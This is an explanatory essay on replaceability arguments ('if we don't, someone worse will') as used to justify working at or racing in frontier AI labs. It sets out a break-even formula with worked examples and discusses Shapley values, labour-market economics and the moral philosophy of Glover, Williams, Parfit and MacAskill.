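# "If We Don't, Someone Worse Will": Judging Replaceability Arguments in AI Safety Decisions

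## What the replaceability argument says

A replaceability argument defends an act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do the same thing or something worse, so the act does little or no harm, or even some good. People have long defended jobs in banking, oil and arms this way. Many of those who now build advanced AI make the same argument, including some who think AI may kill everyone.

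In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and left the industry. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

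Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If I do not do this, a substitute will do it anyway.
2. The substitute would do it no better than I would.
3. So my doing it adds no harm.
4. So I may do it.

A substitute is the specific person, company or country that would act in my place. Evidence can count for or against the claims that a substitute exists and that it would do no better. The other two lines are inferences, and each depends on an unstated assumption. "Adds no harm" follows only if the substitute would do as much of the same thing, and as soon. If a company trains a dangerous model two years before its rival would have, everyone trying to prepare has two years less to do it. "I may do it" follows only if an act that adds no harm is always permissible, which many moral philosophers deny.

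The argument also depends on what "this" refers to. It is fairly easy to believe that somebody will eventually build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if Anthropic does not. But a company approving a training run is deciding something closer to whether to train a particular model this autumn with particular safeguards, and it is harder to believe that somebody else would otherwise do the same. The substitute also depends on who stops. A rival company would take Anthropic's place, while Coxon's place would go to whoever Anthropic hired next, who may be just as worried as he was. An employee who defends their job with the company's argument is therefore overlooking that their own substitute is the next hire, not a rival company.

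### "It makes no difference" and "someone worse would do it"

The argument has a weak form and a strong form, and people switch between them. In the weak form, whoever takes my place would do about the same thing, so my choice makes no difference. Ben Kuhn, who thinks people greatly exaggerate the point, summarizes this form in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* as the claim that it is fine to take a job in an unethical industry because someone else would otherwise take it and the industry would have the same effect on the world. In the strong form, whoever takes my place would do something worse, so taking part is a kind of public service.

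The strong form needs more evidence than the weak form. For a job at a bank, knowing that many qualified people have applied may be enough to believe the weak form. To believe the strong form, I have to know something about who the other applicants are, how they would behave once hired, and whether the job allows enough freedom for the difference in behaviour to matter. I also have to show that this difference outweighs any harm I add by taking part, for instance by giving the bank one more capable employee than it would have had.

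*The replaceability effect* is an early post from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It starts with the weak form of the argument, that if you turn down a banking job, someone else will get it. Within a few lines it adds a stronger claim, that a reader who worries about ethics very probably cares more about ethics than the replacement would. It supports this only with an openly stated assumption that lots of bankers are not particularly ethically motivated. The post has better evidence about donations. Its imagined banker gives away half of what he earns, while the top fifth of spenders, which includes almost all bankers, donate on average about 0.4 percent of their spending. This is a measurable difference between the banker and his likely replacement, but it concerns how he uses his salary and is no evidence that he would run the trading desk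 more responsibly.

"Worse" is also ambiguous, because a substitute can be less scrupulous than I am or less able. When the work is harmful, having fewer scruples can increase the harm, while having less ability can reduce it. An engineer with fewer scruples and less talent may well take longer to build the dangerous thing. So if someone says of a harmful job that "they would only hire somebody worse" and means somebody less competent, they have given a reason to turn it down.

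In AI, people mostly rely on the strong form of the argument. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever is least worried. Both report what people believe about their rivals, and a check of the argument has to go far beyond those beliefs, though it must start with them.

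In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains a decision to join the company while putting the probability that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. Carlsmith argues that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify that risk for any developer, Anthropic included, and that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. If that is right, a developer whose replaceability argument fails has no other viable justification. A footnote adds that it is easy to give bad justifications of this kind, such as the weak form with a motive attached, that others will build it regardless and "I want to be part of the action". According to the post, even the good versions would no longer apply if governments and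 companies could agree on and enforce a halt until the science of safety had caught up, because no one else would then be building superintelligence.

### The surgeon, and what 80,000 Hours took back

Replaceability arguments rest on the difference between direct and counterfactual impact. In the standard example, you become a surgeon and perform 100 life-saving operations. Your direct impact is the 100 lives you save yourself. But if you had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and would have saved many of the same patients. Your counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if you had chosen differently, so it is smaller than 100 lives.

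Jeff Kaufman gave a similar example with numbers in *Replaceability* (2012). A surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70 performs about 4,000 operations. Suppose she retires at 47 instead. Her colleagues cover her operations while the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have saved.

The argument also applies when the replacement would be slightly worse at the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), MacAskill, a founder of 80,000 Hours, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next candidate would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. He then applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her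 in the job than it would with the person who would otherwise have had it, and he thinks this is unlikely. She might therefore do more good by taking the job and giving away her salary than by working for a charity.

The subtraction is itself a simplification, because the person who would have taken the post does something else instead, perhaps displacing a third person, and so on. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) distinguishes a simple analysis, which compares you with your replacement, from one that follows the whole chain of displacements.

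80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started, and promoted it from about 2012. In July 2015 it published a partial retraction, *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. Benjamin Todd, whose thesis had drawn the more careful distinction three years earlier, wrote there that the charity had at times presented "a misleadingly simple view". It had suggested that direct impact typically counts for almost nothing, used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and been slow to correct people who gave the idea too much weight. Todd worried that this had kept some readers away from valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and apologised on behalf of the charity.

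The post describes two misuses of the argument. The first is ignoring direct harm, as when you want a harmful job for the salary or experience and reason that the harm doesn't matter because someone else would do the job if you didn't. The second is ignoring direct good, as when you could work at an excellent charity but reason that you would achieve little because someone else would take your place.

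Both go wrong at the same point. The argument establishes that your impact is less than it looks, but not how much less, and people take it to be near zero. Todd writes that even if your true impact is half of what you appear to do directly, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm", and the same goes for good. We also don't usually know that the fraction is small. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, in which case you are not replaceable at all. If you were the top candidate, you may be much better at the job than the runner-up, who is free to do something useful elsewhere if you take the post. Todd therefore recommended either researching the particular case thoroughly, such as by asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, or relying on other considerations, such as whether the organisation does important work and whether you would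 be good at it.

This matters more for AI than for banking. Suppose someone thinks a project has a real chance of killing everyone, and that others would replace nine tenths of his contribution if he didn't take part. The remaining tenth is still a very large expected harm. It may be worth accepting for some larger good, but he can't treat it as zero.

The two misuses also give a quick test of consistency. A researcher who joins an AI company cannot dismiss the harm of her job because someone else would do it, and then count her safety research there in full, as if nobody else would have done it. She may be harder to replace in the safety research than in the harmful part of the job, since safety research takes rare skills, but she has to argue for that.

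80,000 Hours retracted the suggestion that a job's counterfactual impact is usually obvious and usually zero, but not the basic idea that people should consider counterfactuals. Todd still thought that advice which looks only at direct impact is shallow, and that a job which does visible good can have a counterfactual impact near zero, or even a negative one if you do worse than your replacement would have.

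### Frontier labs and the people who fear them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Which companies qualify changes over time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), as updated in August 2024, also counted Meta among the leaders and listed Mistral and xAI as contenders.

Much of what these companies do is capabilities work, meaning research or engineering that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that building larger models with more computing power and data probably speeds up progress most, and that better algorithms and better data may also contribute a lot. Adapting a finished model for particular uses contributes less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model. Most jobs at a frontier lab, including marketing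 and sales, therefore help advance capabilities. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of data before anyone adapts it for use, so he did core capabilities work.

Safety work is not always easy to separate from work that advances AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique, but it has also made models more useful and so has arguably sped up the whole field.

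People who fear AI have several reasons to work at the companies building it. Much of the important safety research takes place there, and the labs offer stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than researchers could find elsewhere. The labs also need people to keep the models from being stolen and to write the rules for releasing them. Some hope that a careful company will lead others to be more careful. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 tying further development to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within a year or so. The jobs also appeal for ordinary reasons, since they are prestigious, teach a great deal, and pay well enough that some people stay longer than they think they should.

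Most of these are not replaceability arguments. Someone who joins a lab because she can do better safety research there is making a claim about the good she will do. Replaceability can only weaken that claim, since someone else might have done the same research. She needs the replaceability argument when she has to justify the capabilities work that she or her colleagues do, and the existence of a company that builds what she fears.

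### Four decisions

The argument turns up in four kinds of decision about AI, with a different substitute in each.

- A person who thinks AI dangerous takes a job at a frontier lab, because the lab would otherwise hire someone else, perhaps someone who worries less.
- A researcher publishes a method that makes AI systems more capable, because another group would soon find it and publish it anyway.
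- An employee or adviser keeps quiet about a lab's failings, because speaking out would cost them their influence and someone more pliable would take their place.
- A company or a government races, which means that it develops AI faster than it thinks safe, because rivals are developing it too.

Evidence about one of these substitutes is rarely evidence about another. A thousand applicants for a post at Anthropic are some evidence that Anthropic could fill it, but not evidence of what a rival would do if Anthropic shut down. In the case of racing, a company that believes a rival will build the technology must still decide how fast to build it itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long held that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he repeats the point and then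 calls for AI companies, including his own, to slow down.

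## How to estimate what your choice changes

The same calculation works for all four decisions. It compares the expected harm if you act with the expected harm if you refuse. It requires five estimates, which are easiest to make in order.

The first step is to name the substitute, or to describe them as specifically as "the second candidate on the shortlist" or "the lab that released a comparable model last spring", because nobody can check what "someone" would do. Writing down the act as well, with a date, keeps the later estimates about the same thing.

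The next quantity is p, the substitution probability, which is the chance that a substitute does the thing if you refrain. With several rivals, p is the chance that at least one of them does it. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of acting, p is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. But rivals who buy the same chips and answer to the same regulators don't decide independently. If whatever stops one of them would stop them all, p is 0.5, the same as for a single rival.

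The next step is to compare the harm you would do, H_me, with the harm the substitute would do, H_sub. Both are expected harms, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, minus the good the work does. The units don't matter as long as both use the same ones, so someone who sees an 8 percent chance of catastrophe from their own project and a 10 percent chance from a rival's can enter 8 and 10, or 80 and 100. It is safer to base H_me on how people in your position have behaved under commercial pressure than on how you intend to behave.

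The fourth estimate is the lead time, or how much later the thing would have happened without you. The calculation uses B, the value of the delay your refusal would cause. A year's delay may prevent a good deal of harm if, during that year, a legislature passes a safety law or researchers learn to detect deception in models. If nobody would use the extra time, B is small even when the delay is long.

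The last step is to estimate how rivals would react if you act. A new model may push competitors to release theirs sooner and with less testing, or it may draw investors into the field. R is the extra harm from these reactions, and it can be negative if your example makes rivals more careful, as 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's safety policy did. Harm from rivals' reactions to the substitute belongs in H_sub.

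### The test and a worked example

On outcomes alone, acting is better than refusing only if

H_me + R < p × (H_sub − B)

The left side is the harm to expect if you act. The right side is the harm to expect if you refuse. With probability p the substitute acts anyway, but later, so the harm is H_sub minus the value of the delay. With probability 1 − p nobody acts and there is no harm. Dividing both sides by (H_sub − B) gives the break-even probability, the value p has to exceed before acting is the better choice:

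break-even p = (H_me + R) ÷ (H_sub − B)

In a made-up example, the substitute would do 100 units of harm and you would do 80. If R and B are both zero, the break-even probability is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8.

| Situation | p | R | B | Harm if you act | Harm if you refuse | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution very likely | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 90 | saves 10 |
| Substitution fairly likely | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 | adds 20 |
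| Rivals speed up in response | 0.9 | 15 | 0 | 95 | 90 | adds 5 |
| Refusal buys useful time | 0.9 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 76.5 | adds 3.5 |
| Rivals speed up and refusal buys time | 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 95 | 76.5 | adds 18.5 |

At p = 0.9, either a reaction from rivals worth 15 or a delay worth 15 would reverse the conclusion. With both, the break-even value of p is 95 ÷ 85, which is more than 1, so acting would be worse even if the substitute were certain to step in.

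The bar is this high because taking part can add much more harm than it can prevent. It prevents 20 units of harm if the substitute would have acted, but adds 80 if nobody would have. The first case therefore has to be four times as likely as the second for you to break even. If the substitute is only slightly worse than you, acting is justified only when substitution is nearly certain. For example, if the substitute would do 100 units of harm and you would do 95, p has to be above 0.95. If you would both do equal harm, as in the weak form of the argument, acting at best makes no difference, and only if p is exactly 1.

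By the same arithmetic, the argument is stronger when the substitute would do much more harm than you. If the substitute would do twice as much harm, the break-even probability falls to 0.5, and if ten times as much, to 0.1. It also falls if rivals become more careful, which makes R negative. With H_me at 80 and H_sub at 100, an R of -10 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7. So a person who takes part in something dangerous to keep it from someone truly reckless needs good evidence of the recklessness, but doesn't need to be sure that the reckless person would succeed.

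A common mistake is to estimate p over a long period and B over a short one. The claim that someone will do it eventually supports a high p only if B covers the whole delay. Suppose a rival is 95 percent likely to build what you decline to build within ten years, but would take two years longer than you. Your version would cause 80 units of harm. The rival's would cause 100 without the delay, and each year of delay prevents 10. Then B is 20, and refusing leaves an expected harm of 0.95 × (100 − 20), or 76, which is less than the 80 from acting. Leaving out the delay gives 0.95 × 100, or 95, for refusing, which wrongly makes acting look less harmful.

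The formula also leaves out what you would do with your time if you refused. The value of anything useful you would do instead counts against acting.

### When two actors would each replace the other

Suppose two labs are each about to release the same dangerous method, and each would release it whatever the other did. One release does 100 units of harm, and a second adds none. If only one lab refused, the harm would still be 100, so each lab's counterfactual share is 0. Yet the 100 units of harm would be avoided if both refused.

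The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides up such a total. Imagine the actors arriving one at a time, record how much each adds to the total on arrival, and average that figure over every possible order of arrival. For n actors, actor i's share is

(1 ÷ n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the group that arrived before i and v(S) is the harm that group would do by itself. Two labs can arrive in two orders. Whichever comes first adds 100 and the other adds 0, so each lab's average is 50.

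Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The same method can be applied to harm. Suppose ten people replicate GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and release it freely, and the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it regardless. If the damage is 10 million units, the Shapley value assigns 1 million to each person.

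Counterfactual shares can also add up to more than the total value produced. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or work alone and produce 10 units each. Each member of the joint project has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the project would fail without them. People comparing 100 with 10 would therefore all join and produce 100 in total, when they could have produced 200 by working separately. Each member's Shapley value is 5, so people comparing that with 10 would work separately. Shapley values always add up to the total, interchangeable actors get equal shares, and an actor who never makes any difference gets nothing.

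The standard reply comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. It takes four people to raise the lift that saves them, and four others are already going. You could join as a fifth or save ten people elsewhere. If the hundred lives are divided equally among five rescuers, your share is 20. That is more than ten, so you join, and the ten die even though the miners would have been saved without you. In a second case, the rescue needs exactly four people, you are the fourth, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred is now only 25, so you leave, and the hundred die. Parfit was criticizing simple division, but Shapley values that treat every rescuer's choice as still open also give 20 and 25, and so lead to the same wrong choices.

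Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the calculation should include only choices that are still open. David Manheim's *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, a post defending Shapley values, and the discussion beneath it attribute this condition to the philosopher Toby Ord. If everyone else has already decided, only one actor's choice is left, and that actor's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. Manheim accepted the condition but thought it is rarely met in full, because large charitable funders deal with each other repeatedly and each adjusts to what the others did last time; AI labs are in much the same position.

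In Manheim's example, three teams can each try to make a vaccine, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of success. A team that knows the other two will try adds only 12.5 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine, because its attempt matters only if it succeeds and both others fail. If a vaccine is worth three times what one attempt costs, no team finds the attempt worthwhile, and if all three reason this way, there is no vaccine. A commenter pointed out that if the other teams are reasoning the same way, no team can assume the others will try, so the 12.5-point estimate is wrong. The commenter suggested that the three teams talk to each other.

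For a single decision, the counterfactual is the right guide, provided that it includes how others would respond. When I ask what I should do, Parfit wrote in the draft *What We Together Do* (1988), "what you do is part of the circumstances". That is no longer true when I ask what we should do. In the two-lab example, the first lab's refusal achieves nothing if the second lab will release the method regardless, but it prevents all the harm if the second lab would hold back in response, in which case p is 0. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the counterfactual view along these lines. One of its readers added that sharing out credit is a different task from choosing what to do, which settles much of the dispute.

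Shapley values are better suited to the first task, such as deciding how much each lab should pay towards repairing the damage. Even there, the answer depends on whom you count as an actor. Suppose the first lab consists of two teams and can release nothing without both. If you count the teams as separate actors, they get about 17 units each and the second lab gets 67, so the first lab's total share drops from 50 to 33 although the harm is unchanged. A set of zeros is still a reliable sign that the labs should be looking for an agreement, since together they can prevent a harm that neither can prevent alone.

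### When you cannot name the substitute

Unlike the two labs, a job applicant often doesn't know who their substitute is, and the effects of accepting a job spread through a whole labour market. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, worked through those effects in *Replaceability*, a January 2013 blog post with the same title as Kaufman's. He presents a series of analyses, each meant to be less naive than the one before.

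Christiano's first estimate counts the direct consequences of doing the job. The second counts only the difference between you and your substitute, which is how you would spend the salary and anything you would do differently. The third adds the effect on wages. Taking the job adds one person to the supply of willing workers, which lowers pay very slightly, and employers then hire slightly more people, so a little more of the work gets done than if you had stayed away. In the fourth, Christiano supposes that workers move easily between industries when pay changes, in which case the extra work is small and how you would spend the salary again matters most.

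The fifth follows the whole chain of displacements, as Todd had done in 2012. Nobody could trace the many small steps in that chain, so Christiano looks at the end result. If the market was using everyone's labour roughly efficiently before you came and still is afterwards, your effect is the same whichever job you took, as if you had done whatever work the economy rewards most at the margin.

The last analysis also accounts for workers caring about things other than pay. If you choose a job partly on ethical grounds, you slightly change how much the workforce as a whole weighs values against money, and that slightly changes which jobs get done. Refusing harmful work then has some effect even if the employer fills the post the next day, because such work becomes a little harder to staff. Christiano noted that this reasoning fails for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs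 nobody else would consider.

Christiano wasn't sure that the later analyses were sound, and the fifth needs particular care when the work is dangerous. Pay is a fair guide to the good a worker does only if it reflects harm to outsiders, and AI labs don't pay researchers less to account for the risk of catastrophe. The estimate also depends on the chain of displacements. If you accept a post at one frontier lab and the runner-up goes to another, you have added a person to the field, but if the runner-up returns to university safety research, you have also kept someone in useful work.

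The third analysis is the easiest to put numbers on. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan did so in 2014, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by asking how many additional jobs of a given kind exist, on average, because one more person wants to do them. In the standard model the answer lies between 0 and 1. Let s be the number of people who would leave the field if pay fell by a small amount, and d the number of extra people employers would hire at the lower pay. Then

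jobs added = d ÷ (s + d), and so p = s ÷ (s + d)

If workers and employers respond equally, one entrant adds half a job and p is 0.5. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, the entrant adds a quarter of a job and p is 0.75.

Half a job is an average over possible outcomes. If your arrival lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that this leads some employer to hire one more person, you have added half a job in expectation. Most employers won't notice one extra applicant, but if a thousand would change how many people they hire, one has on average a thousandth of that effect.

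The model also shows which features of a job affect p. Where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical and barrister training, an entrant adds almost no jobs and p is close to 1. The same is true where employers deliberately pay more than they need to and turn qualified people away. 80,000 Hours expected an entrant to add less than half a job in banking and consultancy, where workers can easily go elsewhere, and more than half in charities, where people stay because they want that kind of work. When an employer struggles to fill a highly specialised post, an entrant adds close to a whole job and p is close to 0.

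These figures cover only the number of people doing the work. Differences in how well or responsibly they do it still have to go into H_me and H_sub.

In a comment under *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 additional jobs for ordinary competitive markets, which corresponds to a p between 0.8 and 0.2. This is a rule of thumb from theory, not a measured rate. If it is roughly right, a worker who would do 80 units of harm to the substitute's 100 breaks even only if p is 0.8, the top of the range. Christiano, also commenting there, agreed that many, perhaps most, appeals to replaceability among effective altruists make the analysis worse. Kuhn had argued that real hiring is too opaque for such calculations. Christiano doubted that this is a reason to assume that each person who joins adds one whole worker, and would start from supply and demand unless the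 particular case gave good reason not to.

### When p is uncertain

Few people can estimate p to one decimal place, so it helps to work out the break-even probability before writing down a range for p. If the break-even figure is 0.8 and your range runs from 0.3 to 0.6, you don't need to narrow it, since acting is worse throughout. If the range runs from 0.5 to 0.95, the verdict depends on where p lies, and more evidence is worth some effort to get. If you have to choose before you can get it, you can use the average value of p, because the expected harm from refusing rises in proportion to p. When every value in the range is equally likely, the average is the midpoint, here 0.725, which is below 0.8, so acting is still worse.

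Averages mislead when the estimates are correlated, as they often are. A close rival makes p high and B low, while a distant one makes p low and B high, so it is better to calculate each scenario separately. Suppose a close rival means p = 0.95 and B = 0, so refusing leaves an expected harm of 95, and a distant rival means p = 0.5 and B = 30, so refusing leaves 35. If the two scenarios are equally likely, refusing leaves an average of 65, compared with 80 for acting. Someone who considers only the close rival will act, even though refusing is better on these numbers.

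People also tend to round p up. "They would probably have done it anyway" may be true at p = 0.7, and it may then feel reasonable to act as if it were certain. Another of Parfit's examples shows why this is a mistake. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Both shafts are flooding, and you can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine wherever they are. You should close the third because it saves nine, while each of the others saves five on average, even though one of the others would have saved all ten. Similarly, acting at p = 0.7 in the worked example has a 70 percent chance of turning out for the better but still adds 10 units of expected harm, because the harm it would add in the other 30 percent of cases is much larger than the harm it would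 prevent.

Evidence that the substitute has already committed resources should move the estimate more than anything it has announced. A rival that has bought the chips, hired the team and begun a similar training run raises p a great deal, and so does a second finalist whom the employer was ready to appoint. A post that stayed open for six months lowers p, as does a rival that has promised a similar product for years without producing one. If someone has turned down the same kind of opportunity before, what happened next is the nearest thing to a direct observation of p.

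Rivals' actions after yours are much weaker evidence, because your action may have influenced them. If a lab releases a new kind of model and three competitors follow within a year, they may have followed because the lab had shown that such a model could be built and would sell. The lab therefore can't conclude from their releases alone that one of them would have released it anyway. To estimate p, you need to know what rivals were doing before the release, or what they did in cases where nobody went first.

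How you refuse can also change p. If an engineer quietly declines an offer, the employer can call the next candidate. Declining publicly and giving reasons may make that candidate hesitate, or it may only advertise the vacancy. It therefore helps to decide which kind of refusal you are considering before you estimate p.

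## Whether being replaceable makes an act permissible

Even if a substitute certainly exists, would act just as soon and would do no better than you, getting from "my doing it adds no harm" to "I may do it" requires a moral premise. Philosophers have argued about that premise since the 1970s, often using weapons research as their example.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Few of us would take the argument seriously from them, yet people who judge acts by their consequences find it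 hard to say what is wrong with the argument.

### Small differences and no difference

Glover separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that my act makes only an insignificant difference, and that it makes none at all.

Someone who gives nothing to famine relief because a donation would be a drop in the ocean makes the claim about insignificance. Glover calls this an illusion of size, since saving one life matters as much when millions of others are hungry. The claim is harder to answer when the effect on each person is tiny. If I run an electric heater during a power shortage, I may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. If harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine add up to one noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm.

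He defends the principle with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they come back with moral qualms, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but each bandit can claim to have done no one any noticeable harm, since nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Anyone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero has to accept this defence.

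Even consequentialists disagree about the principle. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), objects that belonging to a group that does harm doesn't imply that my own act had any bad results, so my "share" of the total doesn't measure what I changed. Kagan thinks that such acts do make a difference, and that consequentialists should condemn them for that reason instead. Parfit's example of the trapped miners raises the same doubt about shares.

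Divisibility does not answer the weapons scientist. It deals with harms that many people cause together, each adding a little, whereas he says that someone else would have made his whole contribution. An engineer at a frontier lab may well use both defences. The bandits are a good reply to her claim that she is one of thousands and her part is tiny, but not to her claim that the lab would have hired someone just like her.

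### What a refusal does

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?", a common reply to "someone else will do it", does not refute the argument. To fit the scientist's situation, the question must be what would happen if every suitable biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Roughly the same research would go ahead, as the scientist claimed. Ignoring how others will behave can be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off that considered only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed as a result.

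Glover has more confidence in side effects. The other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness, so if the scientist takes the job, whatever the runner-up does instead is only moderately likely to benefit anyone. If he refuses, he can look for something useful to do. If he takes the job, the disappointed applicants will also complain about the lack of jobs in science and do nothing to discredit weapons research. If he turns the job down on principle, people who respect him, including colleagues, may think a little worse of such research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

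Taking the job may also change him. If he accepts it to slow the research down, doing as little as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive people all the time, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine that habit to one part of life. Some effects also build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence falls and still fewer people buy it. A few refusals might start a similar spiral in a profession, though one can rarely say how many it would take.

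These effects often tip the balance against taking the job, but not always. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence over his colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. For this scientist, the side effects may favour taking the job, and Glover thinks we should then accept the argument. He rejects a list of absolute prohibitions as an alternative, because nobody has said how to decide what goes on it. He also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may even come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer because I kept my own hands clean.

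Finally, he concludes that when the argument does succeed, it may be better not to say so in public, since most people don't reason carefully and tend to favour themselves. He admits to burying this point at the end of the paper.

### George, Jim and integrity

Bernard Williams had already described a similar chemist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who would probably advance the research faster. The colleague admits that he wants George partly because this man's zeal alarms him. The case illustrates the strong form of the replaceability argument, and all its facts favour that argument.

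Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He traces it to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. On this view, it makes no difference in itself whether George or his rival does the research. But George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. If he has to drop that opposition whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more happiness, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

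Williams doesn't conclude that people may always refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In his other example, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He insists that the soldiers remain responsible for what they do. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. One could say the same to a company that claims its rivals have left it no choice.

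Glover replied that people can revise their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone who feels revulsion at experiments on animals may think about what medicine gains from them and decide the first reaction was exaggerated. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait had too strong a hold on him. If Jim refused in order to protect his integrity, when shooting would have saved nineteen lives, Glover would think him self-absorbed.

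Integrity is also inadequate as the only objection. It gives George a reason to refuse because he hates chemical weapons, but it gives none to his zealous rival, who has no such commitment. An objection to the work itself has to be based on the harm to the people it may kill.

### When nobody ends up worse off

MacAskill discusses both the harm and the integrity objections in the paper that gives the example of the petrochemical engineer, whom he calls Sophie. He asks which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, a narrower question than what is permissible. He answers that well-paid but morally controversial work is often the better choice for someone who will give much of the money away.

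The obvious objection is that Sophie would be harming some people to help others, like a surgeon who kills one patient to save five with his organs. MacAskill replies that the surgeon's victim loses his life, whereas Sophie's supposed victims lose nothing if, as he expects, she adds nothing to the company's emissions. She doesn't shift the harm onto new victims either, because carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly. He thinks each of the world's poorest people would want her to take the job if they understood the situation, since they might gain from her donations and would have no risk of losing. He compares her to Jim, whose one victim would have died anyway.

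Taking the job often changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement, so she will hurt different people. MacAskill thinks it can still be better to take such a job if the harm is a side effect she foresees but doesn't intend. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, the good she does with the money she earns has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not be enough to justify killing 100.

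MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George's integrity but thinks that few job applicants are like George. Many have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and some who do have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A climate campaigner may detest oil companies only because they usually harm people and the environment. If working for one would reduce that harm, her own values give her reason to consider it. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm and used the salary to support Karl Marx.

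He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard and child trafficker. He argues that a morally sensitive person could hardly bear to do such work, and that it would discredit the idea of earning money to give away. There are also much stronger objections to such work that don't depend on consequences. He admits that people in merely controversial jobs may burn out, or come to share their colleagues' values and keep the money. To guard against this, he suggests, among other things, that they announce their intentions publicly and try the job for a year or two.

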